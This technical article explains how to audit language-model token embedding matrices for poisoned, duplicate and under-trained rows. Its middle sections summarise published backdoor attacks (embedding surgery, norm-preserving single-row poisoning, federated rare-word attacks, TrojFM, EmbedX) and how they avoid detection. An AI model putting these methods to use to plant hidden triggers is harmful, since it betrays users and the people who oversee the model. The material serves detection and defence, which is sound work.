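# Checking token embedding matrices for poisoned and duplicate entries

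## Token embeddings, backdoors and what the check looks for

A token embedding matrix is a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in a language model's vocabulary. A token is a unit of text that the model handles as one symbol, such as a word, part of a word or a byte. Checking the matrix for poisoning means searching these vectors for signs that someone edited the model directly or planted harmful examples in its training data. An auditor looks for vectors in unusual positions, vectors that have moved far since an earlier version of the model, and pairs of vectors that are identical or nearly so. The search takes little compute and doesn't require running a model that may be compromised. However, models that nobody has attacked also contain such vectors, so finding them doesn't prove tampering.

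### From text to rows

Before a model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that this method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text by fixed rules, which come from a smaller dataset than the model's training data. The tokenizer can turn "now", "Now" and " now" (with a leading space) into three separate tokens. Each token has a number that selects one row of the embedding matrix. The model receives that row, not the spelling, so any similarity between the rows for "now" and "Now" has to come from training.

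The embedding table is too big to read by eye. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) gives a total of 537 million numbers for a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token.

A model uses such a table in two places. The input embedding matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start, and the output embedding matrix turns the model's final vector $h$ into one score per token at the end. The score of token $i$ is the dot product of $h$ with the token's row in the output matrix, computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

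A model can use the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended this design, now known as tied embeddings, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. They expected similar words to have similar rows in either role, because a network should react similarly to synonyms in its input and give interchangeable words similar scores in its output. Tying saves a lot of memory in small models and little in large ones. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the open Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

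In an untied model, the auditor has two matrices to check and cannot directly compare a row in one with a row in the other, because training gives the matrices unrelated coordinates. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.012 between a token's input row and its output row, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

That scale is cosine similarity, and together with row length it carries most of the check. Write $e_i$ for the row of token $i$ and $d$ for the number of entries in it. Its length is

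$$\|e_i\| = \sqrt{e_{i1}^2 + e_{i2}^2 + \dots + e_{id}^2}$$

and the cosine similarity of two rows is their dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The formula divides by the lengths, so a row and a copy scaled to twice its length have a cosine of exactly 1 even though they are not duplicates. Some papers report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

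### How training places a row

Rows start as small random vectors. At each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every number that contributed to the error. The gradient is the size and direction of the needed adjustment.

An untied input row gets a gradient only in steps where its token occurs in the batch. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, whether or not they get a gradient. The input row of a token that never occurs therefore stays near its starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero.

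Output rows behave quite differently, since every one of them takes part in every prediction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, give the gradient for the output row of token $i$ as

$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. The optimizer moves each row against its gradient. So the correct token's row moves towards $h$, and all other rows move away from $h$, each in proportion to its probability. A token that never occurs only ever receives pushes away. All such tokens receive much the same pushes, and Land and Bartolo use the common direction that results to find them.

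A tied matrix receives gradients from both the input and output sides, but not equally. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient signal over the first 1,000 steps. The released model's tied matrix also resembled the output matrix of its untied counterpart more than the input matrix (0.72 against 0.53, after a linear map to align the coordinates). A tied matrix is therefore best audited as an output matrix, in which an unused token's vector is not necessarily short.

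### The direction that all rows share

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, noticed that all rows except the correct token's row move in the same direction at any step, and argued that the whole table drifts as a result. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found this explanation incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all rows add up to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row exactly where it began. The drift also requires Adam, the optimizer most language model developers use. Adam divides the adjustment to each number in the table by a running estimate of how large that number's gradients usually are. The estimate is small for rare tokens, so Adam enlarges their steps, and the adjustments no longer cancel.

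Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, tested this by running twelve optimizers on a small classification problem in which 128 of 512 classes never occurred. Six of them, including plain gradient descent, kept the average row in place up to rounding error, while the other six, including Adam, moved it by at least 0.36. The drift is large in language models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained tied models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters with standard Adam, and the average row was 40% to 82% as long as a typical row.

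A shared component makes unrelated rows look alike, so the usual remedy is to subtract the average row from every row before computing cosines. Shravan calls this step essential. In his figures for six public models, the mean cosine between raw rows is 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, the smallest, and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest. A raw cosine of 0.5 is therefore much more unusual in DeepSeek-V3-Base than in SmolLM2-135M, and a fixed threshold on raw cosines would be a poor choice. Shravan also reports the length of the average row, which is below 0.4 in four of the models but 21.99 in GPT-OSS-120B, which he treats as an extreme case. Yet the mean cosine in that model is only 0.05, so its rows may all be long, or a few very long ones may dominate the average. The mean cosine is the better guide to how much the shared component will distort a comparison.

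Kar proves that the subtraction removes nothing the model uses when the output matrix is untied and trained without weight decay. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The proof doesn't extend to tied matrices, whose rows also serve as input embeddings. For those, the subtraction is a measuring convention, and the auditor should apply it to a copy of the matrix and leave the model unchanged.

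### Frequency leaves its mark on every row

Tokens differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude, and the differences show in both the length and direction of their rows. No universal rule relates length to frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a correlation between the two of −0.41 to −0.66 with standard Adam, but +0.69 to +0.87 with their modified version, which enlarges the steps of all tokens equally. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues saw the lengths of output rows rise with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fall beyond that, while the input rows had barely changed in length since the start of training. An auditor therefore has to compare a row with those of similarly frequent tokens in the same matrix before calling it too long or too short.

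It has been clear since word2vec, an early system for learning word vectors, that a vector's direction depends on how often its word appears. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) describes a test with artificial words of graded frequency. The direction of their vectors changed smoothly from the most frequent word to the rarest, independently of meaning. Two rare tokens can therefore have vectors that point the same way just because both tokens are rare.

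In some models, the rows for rare tokens also move more during training. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked rows across training checkpoints and measured how far each moved from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency. The relation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual family with a different training task. Since attackers favor rare tokens as triggers, the rows of most interest to an auditor are often the noisiest.

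### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. An attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with whatever the user suggests. After this training, the model still answers Lima to the same question, but it answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

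Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 in Khilar's models. A careful attacker leaves clean accuracy unchanged because the owner would notice a drop.

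A trigger token switches the backdoor on, alone or as part of a phrase. The tokenizer in Khilar's example splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon, so the phrase has no row of its own in the embedding matrix. The attack might alter one or more of the four tokens' rows, or none if the attacker freezes the matrix and changes only later parts of the model.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

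A poisoned row is one that an attacker changed, by editing it directly or by planting training data, so that its token helps trigger a backdoor. Whether a row is poisoned depends on its history and its effect on the model, neither of which is visible in the row itself. A duplicate row is identical to another row, and a near-duplicate has a cosine similarity to another row above a stated threshold. These definitions only compare the rows' values and imply nothing about why they match. An under-trained row belongs to a token that appeared rarely or never in the training data. This happens when the tokenizer and the model are built on different texts, usually with no attacker involved.

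A poisoned row can also be a duplicate and belong to an unused token. For example, an attacker might pick an unused token as a trigger and overwrite its row with a copy of another token's row.

Five invented tokens with rows of three numbers are enough to show the difficulty.

| Token | Row | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "now" | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 |
| "Now" | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 |
| unused token | (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.14 |
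| rare token A | (1, 0, 3) | 3.16 |
| rare token B | (1, 0, 3) | 3.16 |

The dot product of "now" and "Now" is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4, and the product of their lengths is 5, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Such a high similarity is normal in a healthy model. In all six of Shravan's models, the rows closest to "run" belonged mostly to variants such as "Run" and " run", which were closer than "running" or "runner". The unused token's row stands out by its length. Tokens A and B are exact duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 1 and equal lengths.

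Raw cosines can also mislead. The unused token and token A have a cosine of 0.89, higher than that of "now" and "Now", although one row is over twenty times as long as the other. Subtracting the average row, (1.02, 0.6, 1.22), brings that pair down to −0.55 and "now" and "Now" to 0.68, while A and B stay at 1. But the subtraction also lengthens the unused row to 1.57, about the same as "now" at 1.62, so the row can no longer be identified by its short length. Lengths therefore have to come from the raw matrix, even when cosines come from the centred one.

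We can't tell from the table's fifteen numbers which of the five tokens, if any, is malicious. Tokens A and B may be two spare entries that a developer filled with the same starting vector, or B may be a trigger whose row an attacker copied from A. The unused token may be a harmless leftover. The token "now" has the most ordinary row, but it may trigger a backdoor elsewhere in the model.

### What the auditor has to work with

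An auditor who downloads a model of unknown origin has only the embedding matrix, and can only compare its rows with one another. Token frequencies would help, but developers rarely publish them, so the auditor has to estimate them from the rows. Land and Bartolo found that row length and direction closely follow the true token counts in OLMo, whose training data is public.

Often the auditor also has a reference model, a trusted earlier version from which the suspect was fine-tuned. The auditor can then compute each token's row shift, which is its row in the suspect minus its row in the reference. Suppose that token B was at (0, 2, 1) in the reference and that the other four rows were the same as now. B's row shift is (1, −2, 2), with a length of 3, and all other shifts are zero. Fine-tuning therefore moved only B, and moved it to the same position as A, which makes the innocent explanation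 about spare entries less plausible. A developer may still have reused B for a purpose of their own. Khilar's auditor has both the base model and about five harmless fine-tunes of it, which show how much ordinary training moves the rows.

An auditor inside the organisation that trained the model may also have the training data. The auditor can then count tokens directly instead of estimating, and look up every example containing B. If there are two hundred and all end in the same strange answer, they are far better evidence of poisoning than anything in the matrix.

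## What poisoning and duplication do to embedding rows

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can overwrite a trigger token's row with a vector made from other rows, which can leave several rows identical. The attacker can instead train a new vector for the token. A trained row usually has no duplicate, so the clearest sign of it is a large row shift. Ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker supplies only training examples, also shifts rows, but less selectively.

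Researchers first demonstrated these attacks between 2020 and 2022, mainly on text classifiers built from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Later work applied the same ideas to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

### One replacement row for several trigger words

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes a model for others to download and fine-tune. The attacker doesn't control the fine-tuning, so the backdoor has to survive it. Rare trigger words help because fine-tuning hardly changes their embedding rows.

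Their technique, embedding surgery, starts with a simple classifier that finds ten words strongly linked to the class the attacker wants. For positive film reviews, these would be words like "great" and "amazing". The attacker then takes the ten words' rows $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ from a copy of the model fine-tuned on clean data, and averages them:

$$v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i$$

Finally, the attacker overwrites every trigger word's row with $v$. Kurita and colleagues used five rare letter pairs as triggers ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb"), so at this point the matrix contained five identical rows.

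The averaging should leave other traces too. Suppose that the ten source rows all have length $L$ and that each pair of them has cosine similarity $c$. The length of the average is then

$$\|v\| = L\sqrt{\frac{1+9c}{10}}$$

For $c = 0.3$, this gives $0.61L$. The cosine similarity between $v$ and each source row is also 0.61, about twice the similarity between the source rows. Real rows differ in length, so these figures are only illustrative. But an auditor might find that a meaningless letter pair has a rather short row whose nearest neighbours are all words of praise.

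The five rows don't stay identical, because after the surgery the attacker trains the whole model on poisoned examples. The training method, RIPPLe, adds a penalty whenever the gradient for the backdoor conflicts with the gradient expected from the victim's fine-tuning. In the film review experiments, each poisoned review contained only one of the five triggers, so the five rows received different gradients and could diverge. The victim's fine-tuning may separate them a little further. The paper's main text doesn't report the resulting distances, so an auditor can't take a similarity threshold from it.

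An attacker could keep the duplicates exact by performing the surgery after RIPPLe, but the backdoor would be weaker. Kurita and colleagues compared the two orders on film reviews, with a high learning rate and small batches in the victim's fine-tuning. The attack success rate was 63.1% with surgery first, 34.9% with surgery last, and 38.6% with surgery alone. The most effective version therefore makes the duplicates inexact, so a search for exact copies alone could miss it.

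When fine-tuning was gentler and the attacker knew the victim's dataset, the full attack worked very well on two of three tasks. The triggers made the model label 100% of negative film reviews as positive and 100% of toxic posts as harmless. They got only 57.8% of spam emails past the filter, possibly because the spam in that dataset is so obvious. An unpoisoned model's corresponding error rates were 4.2%, 7.3% and 0.4%. Performance on clean inputs fell by less than one point in each task.

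Meaningful words can also be triggers. Kurita and colleagues repeated the film review attack with five company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and again achieved 100% success. An auditor who inspects only odd-looking tokens would miss the rows for such names.

### A trained row with its original length

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that an attacker can leave the rest of the model untouched. They froze every weight of a BERT classifier except the trigger word's row $e$. They then inserted the trigger into many sentences and trained the row until the model assigned all of them to the target class. Each training step consists of two updates:

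$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha g, \qquad e \leftarrow e\,\frac{\|e_0\|}{\|e\|}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $e_0$ is the original row. The second update restores the row's original length. Yang and colleagues included it to make the attack harder to notice, and it defeats any check based on row length.

The row's direction still changes, and the row shift captures this. If the new row has cosine similarity $c$ to the old one and the same length, the length of the shift is

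$$\|e - e_0\| = \|e_0\|\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

A row that turns by a right angle without changing length shifts by 1.41 times that length. Yang and colleagues don't report how far their rows turned, but they trained the rows with a learning rate of 0.05, at least a thousand times the rate they used to fine-tune the same classifiers, so a large shift is likely.

The attack succeeded almost every time when the attacker had the dataset on which the victim's model was trained:

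| Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2) | 100% | 92.55% | 92.55% |
| Sentiment of full film reviews (IMDb) | 99.24% | 93.58% | 93.57% |
| Sentiment of product reviews (Amazon) | 100% | 97.03% | 97.00% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 100% | 91.56% | 91.56% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 100% | 91.41% | 91.38% |

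Clean accuracy barely changes because the model never looks up the poisoned row when the text lacks the trigger, so its answers on that text are identical to the original model's. The tiny drops presumably come from test texts that happen to contain the trigger word. Testing the model on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't detect this attack, but comparing the matrix with the original would show one changed row among roughly 30,000.

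The attacker doesn't need data from the victim's task. When Yang and colleagues trained the row on Wikipedia sentences with the trigger inserted, the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time on all five tasks. It succeeded only 73.11% of the time when they trained it on short film review sentences and used it on longer product reviews.

They also planted five backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger word and target label, and nearly all attempts succeeded. Since the five replaced rows serve different labels, there is no reason to expect near-duplicates among them, and a search for similar pairs would probably miss all five.

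Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the single-row backdoor. Its success rate afterwards was between 98.33% and 100% in four combinations of poisoning data and victim data. However, fine-tuning makes the auditor's work harder because it also changes other rows, so the auditor has to identify the poisoned row by the size of its shift.

### Rare-word rows in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants (clients) train copies of a shared model on their own data. They send only their weight changes to a central server, which combines them to update the shared model. Yoo and Kwak (2022) adapted the single-row attack to this setting in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*. A malicious client first trains its copy normally, then trains only the embedding rows of the trigger words on poisoned examples.

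The attack relies on honest clients rarely seeing the trigger words. Their changes to those rows are close to zero, so they dilute the attacker's change but don't oppose it. Suppose ten clients take part in a round. The attacker raises one number in a trigger row by 2, and the other nine leave it alone. If the server averages the changes, the number rises by 0.2, and the backdoor grows a little each time the attacker takes part. If the server uses the median instead, the number doesn't change.

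Yoo and Kwak tested the attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. With 1% of clients malicious, the final success rate on a news classification task ranged from 86.9% to 98.4% and was highest when the news topics were spread most unevenly among clients. On film review sentences, the success rate was over 98% with 0.5% of clients malicious and over 90% with 0.1%. Yoo and Kwak simulated shares below 1% by letting the attacker take part less often.

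These results include a refinement called gradient ensembling, in which the attacker trains the trigger rows against several recent versions of the shared model so that the rows keep working as the other weights change. Gradient ensembling added between 0.9 and 9.7 points. Clean accuracy was practically the same as without an attack. When the attacker trained the entire embedding matrix instead of only the trigger rows, clean accuracy fell and the backdoor became weaker.

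The attack also worked on BART, a model that generates text. Yoo and Kwak made it output a fixed false headline for news articles containing the triggers. The output matched that headline exactly in 63% of cases when 3% of clients were malicious, and in 85% when 5% were.

The server has better evidence than an outside auditor because it receives each client's changes separately, which can show that one client has moved the row of "cf" a long way while the others have hardly changed it. Limiting the total size of each client's update hardly hindered the attack, since a few rows contribute little to the total. Taking the median of each number across clients stopped the attack at realistic shares of malicious clients, and the backdoor became noticeably stronger only when 20% of clients were malicious. However, the run took four to five times as long as with averaging, even though Yoo and Kwak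 used the median only for the embedding matrix.

An outside auditor who receives only the finished model has to compare it with the shared model from before training. Row length would also be an unreliable sign of poisoning. Limiting the length of the trigger rows made the federated attack more successful, so the attacker has no reason to let them grow.

### Trigger rows in large language models

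A large language model has no fixed set of labels, which makes it harder for an attacker to know in advance what the backdoor should do. *TrojFM* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making the model respond the same way to every input that contains the trigger, whatever the task. The attacker trains only the trigger word's stored embedding row, or several rows if the tokenizer splits the word, and freezes all other weights. Nie, Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-8×22B.

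The training works on the model's final vector $h$. Write $h_i$ for this vector after clean text $i$, and $h_i^*$ for the vector after the same text with the trigger inserted. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} D(h_i^*, h_j^*) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i D(h_i, h_i^*)$$

where $D$ is cosine distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part draws all texts with the trigger together, and the second pushes them away from the clean versions. Similar final vectors lead to a similar first word of the answer, which in turn leads to a similar continuation. The attacker doesn't choose what that answer is.

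Success therefore means less here than in the BERT experiments. For classification tasks, Nie and colleagues measured the share of triggered inputs that the model put into its most common class. The share was 86% to 94% for film review sentiment and 80% to 98% for news topics. The sentiment figures are less impressive than they look, because the more common of two classes always has at least half of the inputs. For open questions, the average similarity between answers to triggered inputs ranged from 0.58 to 0.83.

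The TrojFM attack took 2.1 to 8.4 hours of training on a single graphics processor. Performance on four clean test tasks fell by less than two points, but Llama-3-70B became 4.3 points less accurate at predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. The trigger rows are unlikely to have caused this drop, because clean text doesn't select them. One possible cause is that Nie and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, including those in the embedding matrix, to fit the training into memory. If an attacker published such rounded weights, every row would differ slightly from the matching row in the reference model, and the auditor would have to look for rows that differed much more than the rest.

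Nie and colleagues used "invariably", "literally" and "quasi" as triggers, and had ChatGPT insert them where they would fit naturally. None of these is a strange leftover token, so an auditor who searches only rare or under-trained tokens could miss all three. The comparison with the reference model therefore has to cover the whole vocabulary.

The training objective doesn't limit the length of the trigger rows, so their length may change along with their direction. The main text doesn't report lengths or row shifts, but it does report that clean fine-tuning of the three largest models lowered attack success in the classification tasks by at most about five points. The rows evidently remained effective, and they would probably also remain visible in a comparison with the original matrix.

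How an attacker publishes the model can hide the change. TrojFM uses a variant of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on (an adapter) instead of changing the stored weights. If the attacker distributes the adapter as a separate file, the base model's embedding matrix looks clean. The auditor has to merge the adapter into the matrix before checking it.

### Several tokens pulled towards one vector

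*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works with many trigger words and makes it easy to add more. The attacker first freezes the model and searches for a soft trigger, a vector that belongs to no token but pushes the model towards the target output when inserted among an input's embedding vectors. Next, the attacker trains LoRA weights so that the model responds reliably to the soft trigger, with penalties that keep its internal activity similar to that on clean inputs. Finally, the attacker picks some ordinary tokens, called fuses, and moves their embedding vectors towards the soft trigger.

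The design of EmbedX implies that it changes stored rows. Victims type ordinary text into a model they may have downloaded, yet the fuse has to reach the model as a modified vector, and the natural place to store that vector is the fuse's row in the embedding matrix. The attack also changes other weights, so restoring the original rows would disconnect the known fuses from the soft trigger but leave the model's response to the trigger in place.

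Yan and colleagues tested EmbedX on BLOOM-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It reached 100% success on four classification datasets. On an instruction-following task with Llama-3-8B, ten common words such as "truck", "honestly" and "dataset" served as fuses, with success rates of 98% to 99%. Only 1% of prompts without a trigger set off the backdoor. Adding a fuse took less than a second, compared with two minutes or more for attacks that retrain the model for each new trigger, so an attacker could alter many rows quickly.

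A search for near-duplicates may still miss the fuses. Two fuses within distance $r$ of the soft trigger can't be more than $2r$ apart, but a second term in the training keeps each fuse close to its original meaning, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the fuses stay somewhat distant from the soft trigger. The soft trigger is also in a crowded region. With the stealth constraint, it was only 0.10 to 0.15 from ordinary tokens in the prompt, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 without the constraint. The fuses were 0.10 to 0.18 from ordinary tokens. The comparison doesn't include distances between fuses, but even a close pair might look normal in such a crowded region.

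Poisoned rows are easier to find by comparing the embedding matrix with that of a reference model. LoRA training often leaves the embedding matrix frozen, in which case only the trigger tokens' rows would differ from the reference, and even a small shift would be noticeable. The auditor can also check whether the shifted rows are closer to one another than they were in the reference model, since unrelated words such as "truck" and "honestly" have no obvious reason to converge.

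Yan and colleagues tried one defence that examines embedding vectors without a reference. It computes the variance of the numbers in each prompt token's vector and removes tokens with unusual values. For a vector $e$ with $d$ entries and mean entry $m$, the variance is

$$\frac{\|e\|^2}{d} - m^2$$

When $m$ is close to zero, this is practically a test of row length. The defence lowered the attack success rate to between 72% and 86% on five datasets and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3 points. Some of the fuses were evidently unusual enough to detect, but most attacks still worked. The test also covered only the tokens in each prompt, so it doesn't show how many harmless rows the same rule would flag across a whole vocabulary.

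### How far the results apply to newer models

The near-perfect results on BERT may not carry over to other models. When Yan and colleagues compared the single-row attack with EmbedX, it succeeded only 72.5% of the time, while EmbedX succeeded 99% of the time. They don't name the model or dataset they used, so it is unclear whether the larger model or some other condition lowered the single-row attack's success rate.

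*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of attacks under common conditions and found that weight-editing attacks which had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. This finding may not apply to embedding rows, because the paper lists weight editing and manipulation of the embedding layer as separate methods. It also lists attacks in embedding space among the open problems. The language models in the TrojFM and EmbedX experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, so those results don't show how well the attacks would work on 2026 models.

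How well an attack works and how easily an auditor can see its trace are separate matters. An edited row differs from the reference even if the backdoor doesn't work, and a highly successful attack can leave only a small trace, as EmbedX probably does.

### Which check could find which attack

All five attacks target input rows. In an untied model, an attacker can change a trigger's input row and leave its output row unchanged, so a check of the output matrix alone would miss the change. The papers focus on success rates and accuracy, so the expected traces below are inferred from how each attack works. Tokenizer swaps, transplanted tokens and backdoors in deeper layers need separate treatment because they can leave the rows looking normal.

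| Attack | Rows changed | Expected trace | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding surgery (Kurita and colleagues) | The rows of all trigger words, then other weights during poisoned training | Identical rows at first, less similar after training; neighbours linked to the target class | Search for duplicates and near-duplicates; inspection of nearest neighbours; row shift |
| Single-row embedding poisoning (Yang and colleagues) | One row per trigger word | New direction, unchanged length, usually no similar partner | Row shift; insertion of each rare word into test sentences |
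| Rare-word attack in federated learning (Yoo and Kwak) | The rows of a few rare words | Large changes from one client where others send almost none | Comparison of client updates on the server; row shift in the finished model |
| TrojFM (Nie and colleagues) | The row or rows of the trigger word, which may be a common word | A few shifted rows, possibly with changed lengths | Row shift across the whole vocabulary, after merging any adapter |
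| EmbedX (Yan and colleagues) | The rows of all fuses, as the design implies, plus LoRA weights | Small shifts that bring unrelated tokens closer together | Row shift; comparison of similarities before and after; row length in some cases |

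## Sorting the vocabulary and finding under-trained tokens

The rows of under-trained tokens can have very small norms, be nearly identical to one another or lie far from all the rest, so checks for poisoned rows flag them too. An auditor can explain many of these rows by first labelling every token, which needs only the tokenizer and the size of the matrix. Measuring the rows then shows which of the remaining tokens are probably under-trained.

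### Labels that need no measurement

Some rows belong to no token. Developers often round the number of rows up to a convenient size, which leaves padding rows at the end of the matrix. In the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the matrix has 248,320 rows, but the tokenizer uses only 248,077 of them, so no text can select the other 243.

Special tokens are entries that developers add by hand, for example to mark the start of a text. Reserved tokens are special tokens that have no function yet, so developers can use them later without changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo identify special tokens by their names, which are typically in angle or square brackets. But a token with such a name isn't necessarily unused. The marker for a masked word had unexpectedly appeared in the training data of many models, probably because code repositories and programming guides mention such markers and some tokenizers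 accept them as plain text.

Partial UTF-8 sequences are tokens that hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one to four bytes per character. The letter "é" takes two, written 0xC3 and 0xA9 in hexadecimal. Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 byte values so that they can encode any character without its own token. The token for 0xC3 alone is a partial sequence, as is a longer token that covers two bytes of a three-byte character. An auditor can't turn such a token into readable text, which makes it hard to test in a prompt.

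Thirteen byte values (0xC0, 0xC1 and 0xF5 to 0xFF) never occur in valid UTF-8, so their tokens should be untrained. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked the 128 byte values from 0x80 upwards, which occur only inside multi-byte characters, in Qwen3.8-27B and three other open models. In all four models, the rows for the thirteen invalid values looked untrained and the other 115 looked well trained. Those 115 included a few that never appeared in the 540 MB of public text that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate token frequencies, so an auditor shouldn't call a token unseen just because it is missing from a sample of that size.

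Unreachable tokens are those that the tokenizer never produces from text. The test has three steps:

1. Decode the token's number into text.
2. Tokenize that text again.
3. Label the token unreachable if the result is anything other than the original number.

Suppose a vocabulary contains a token for "12", but the tokenizer splits every number into digits. Decoding the token gives "12", and tokenizing that text gives "1" and "2", so the token is unreachable. StableLM2, an open model from Stability AI, has many such tokens because Stability AI added digit splitting to an inherited vocabulary that contained multi-digit numbers. This decode-and-retokenize test doesn't work for partial UTF-8 sequences, which don't decode to valid text.

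The result also depends on the software. Some models come with both a fast and a slow version of their tokenizer. A configuration error in StableLM2 at first kept Land and Bartolo from finding its unreachable tokens. An auditor should run the test with the version that the deployed system uses.

Only some unreachable tokens have trained rows. In the Command R models, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji tokens that developers had added by hand, all of them unreachable and clearly untrained. OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of these did occur in training, which Land and Bartolo traced partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

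Trimming can also make trained tokens unreachable. To save memory, some users delete all tokens that don't occur in a sample of their own text. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) shows why this can break tokenization with byte-pair encoding, which builds each token by merging two smaller pieces (its merge parents). If trimming deletes a parent, the tokenizer can no longer build the longer token, even though its row is still in the matrix. Across 22 languages and four tokenizer families, trimming left a median of 828 of the remaining tokens (5%) unreachable. These tokens occur in ordinary text, so their rows should look normal.

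Merge parents, the pieces that a tokenizer joins into longer tokens, also account for many under-trained tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username " TheNitromeFan" and one of its merge parents, " TheNitrome". The tokenizer almost always merges " TheNitrome" further, so the model hardly ever receives it. The auditor can find such fragments by listing every merge parent and counting how often each remains as a final token in a large text sample. Unlike padding rows, these fragments are usually reachable, because typing one without the rest of the word selects its row.

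### Row length as a sign of missing training

After labelling, the auditor uses the matrix to estimate which tokens received little training. Land and Bartolo use different indicators for tied and untied models. For untied models, they rank tokens by the length of their input rows and treat the shortest as candidates.

This works because only weight decay changes the input row of an absent token. With the usual form of weight decay, learning rate $\alpha$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the length of the row after $T$ steps is

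$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\|\,(1-\alpha\lambda)^T$$

where $e_0$ is the random starting row. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.0003, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and both stay constant, the row shrinks to about 5% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. A token that appears regularly keeps receiving gradients, which counteract the shrinkage.

Measurements on recent models show a wide gap between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues used the padding rows of each model as examples of untrained rows, or the reserved tokens where there was no padding:

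| Model | Typical length of an unused input row | Typical length of an ordinary input row |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

Even quite rare tokens are on the trained side of the gap. In Qwen3.8-27B, tokens that occur about six times per billion tokens of training text, or several thousand times per trillion, still had a typical length of 0.78. The frequencies are rough because Zhang and colleagues had to guess the mixture of training data.

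Row length is much less useful for ranking common tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, it rises with frequency until a token makes up about one in 10,000 tokens, then falls slightly. It peaks at about one in 100,000 in Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, and shows no peak in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. A row that is shorter than average may therefore belong to a very common token, so a short row indicates missing training only if its length is close to that of known unused rows.

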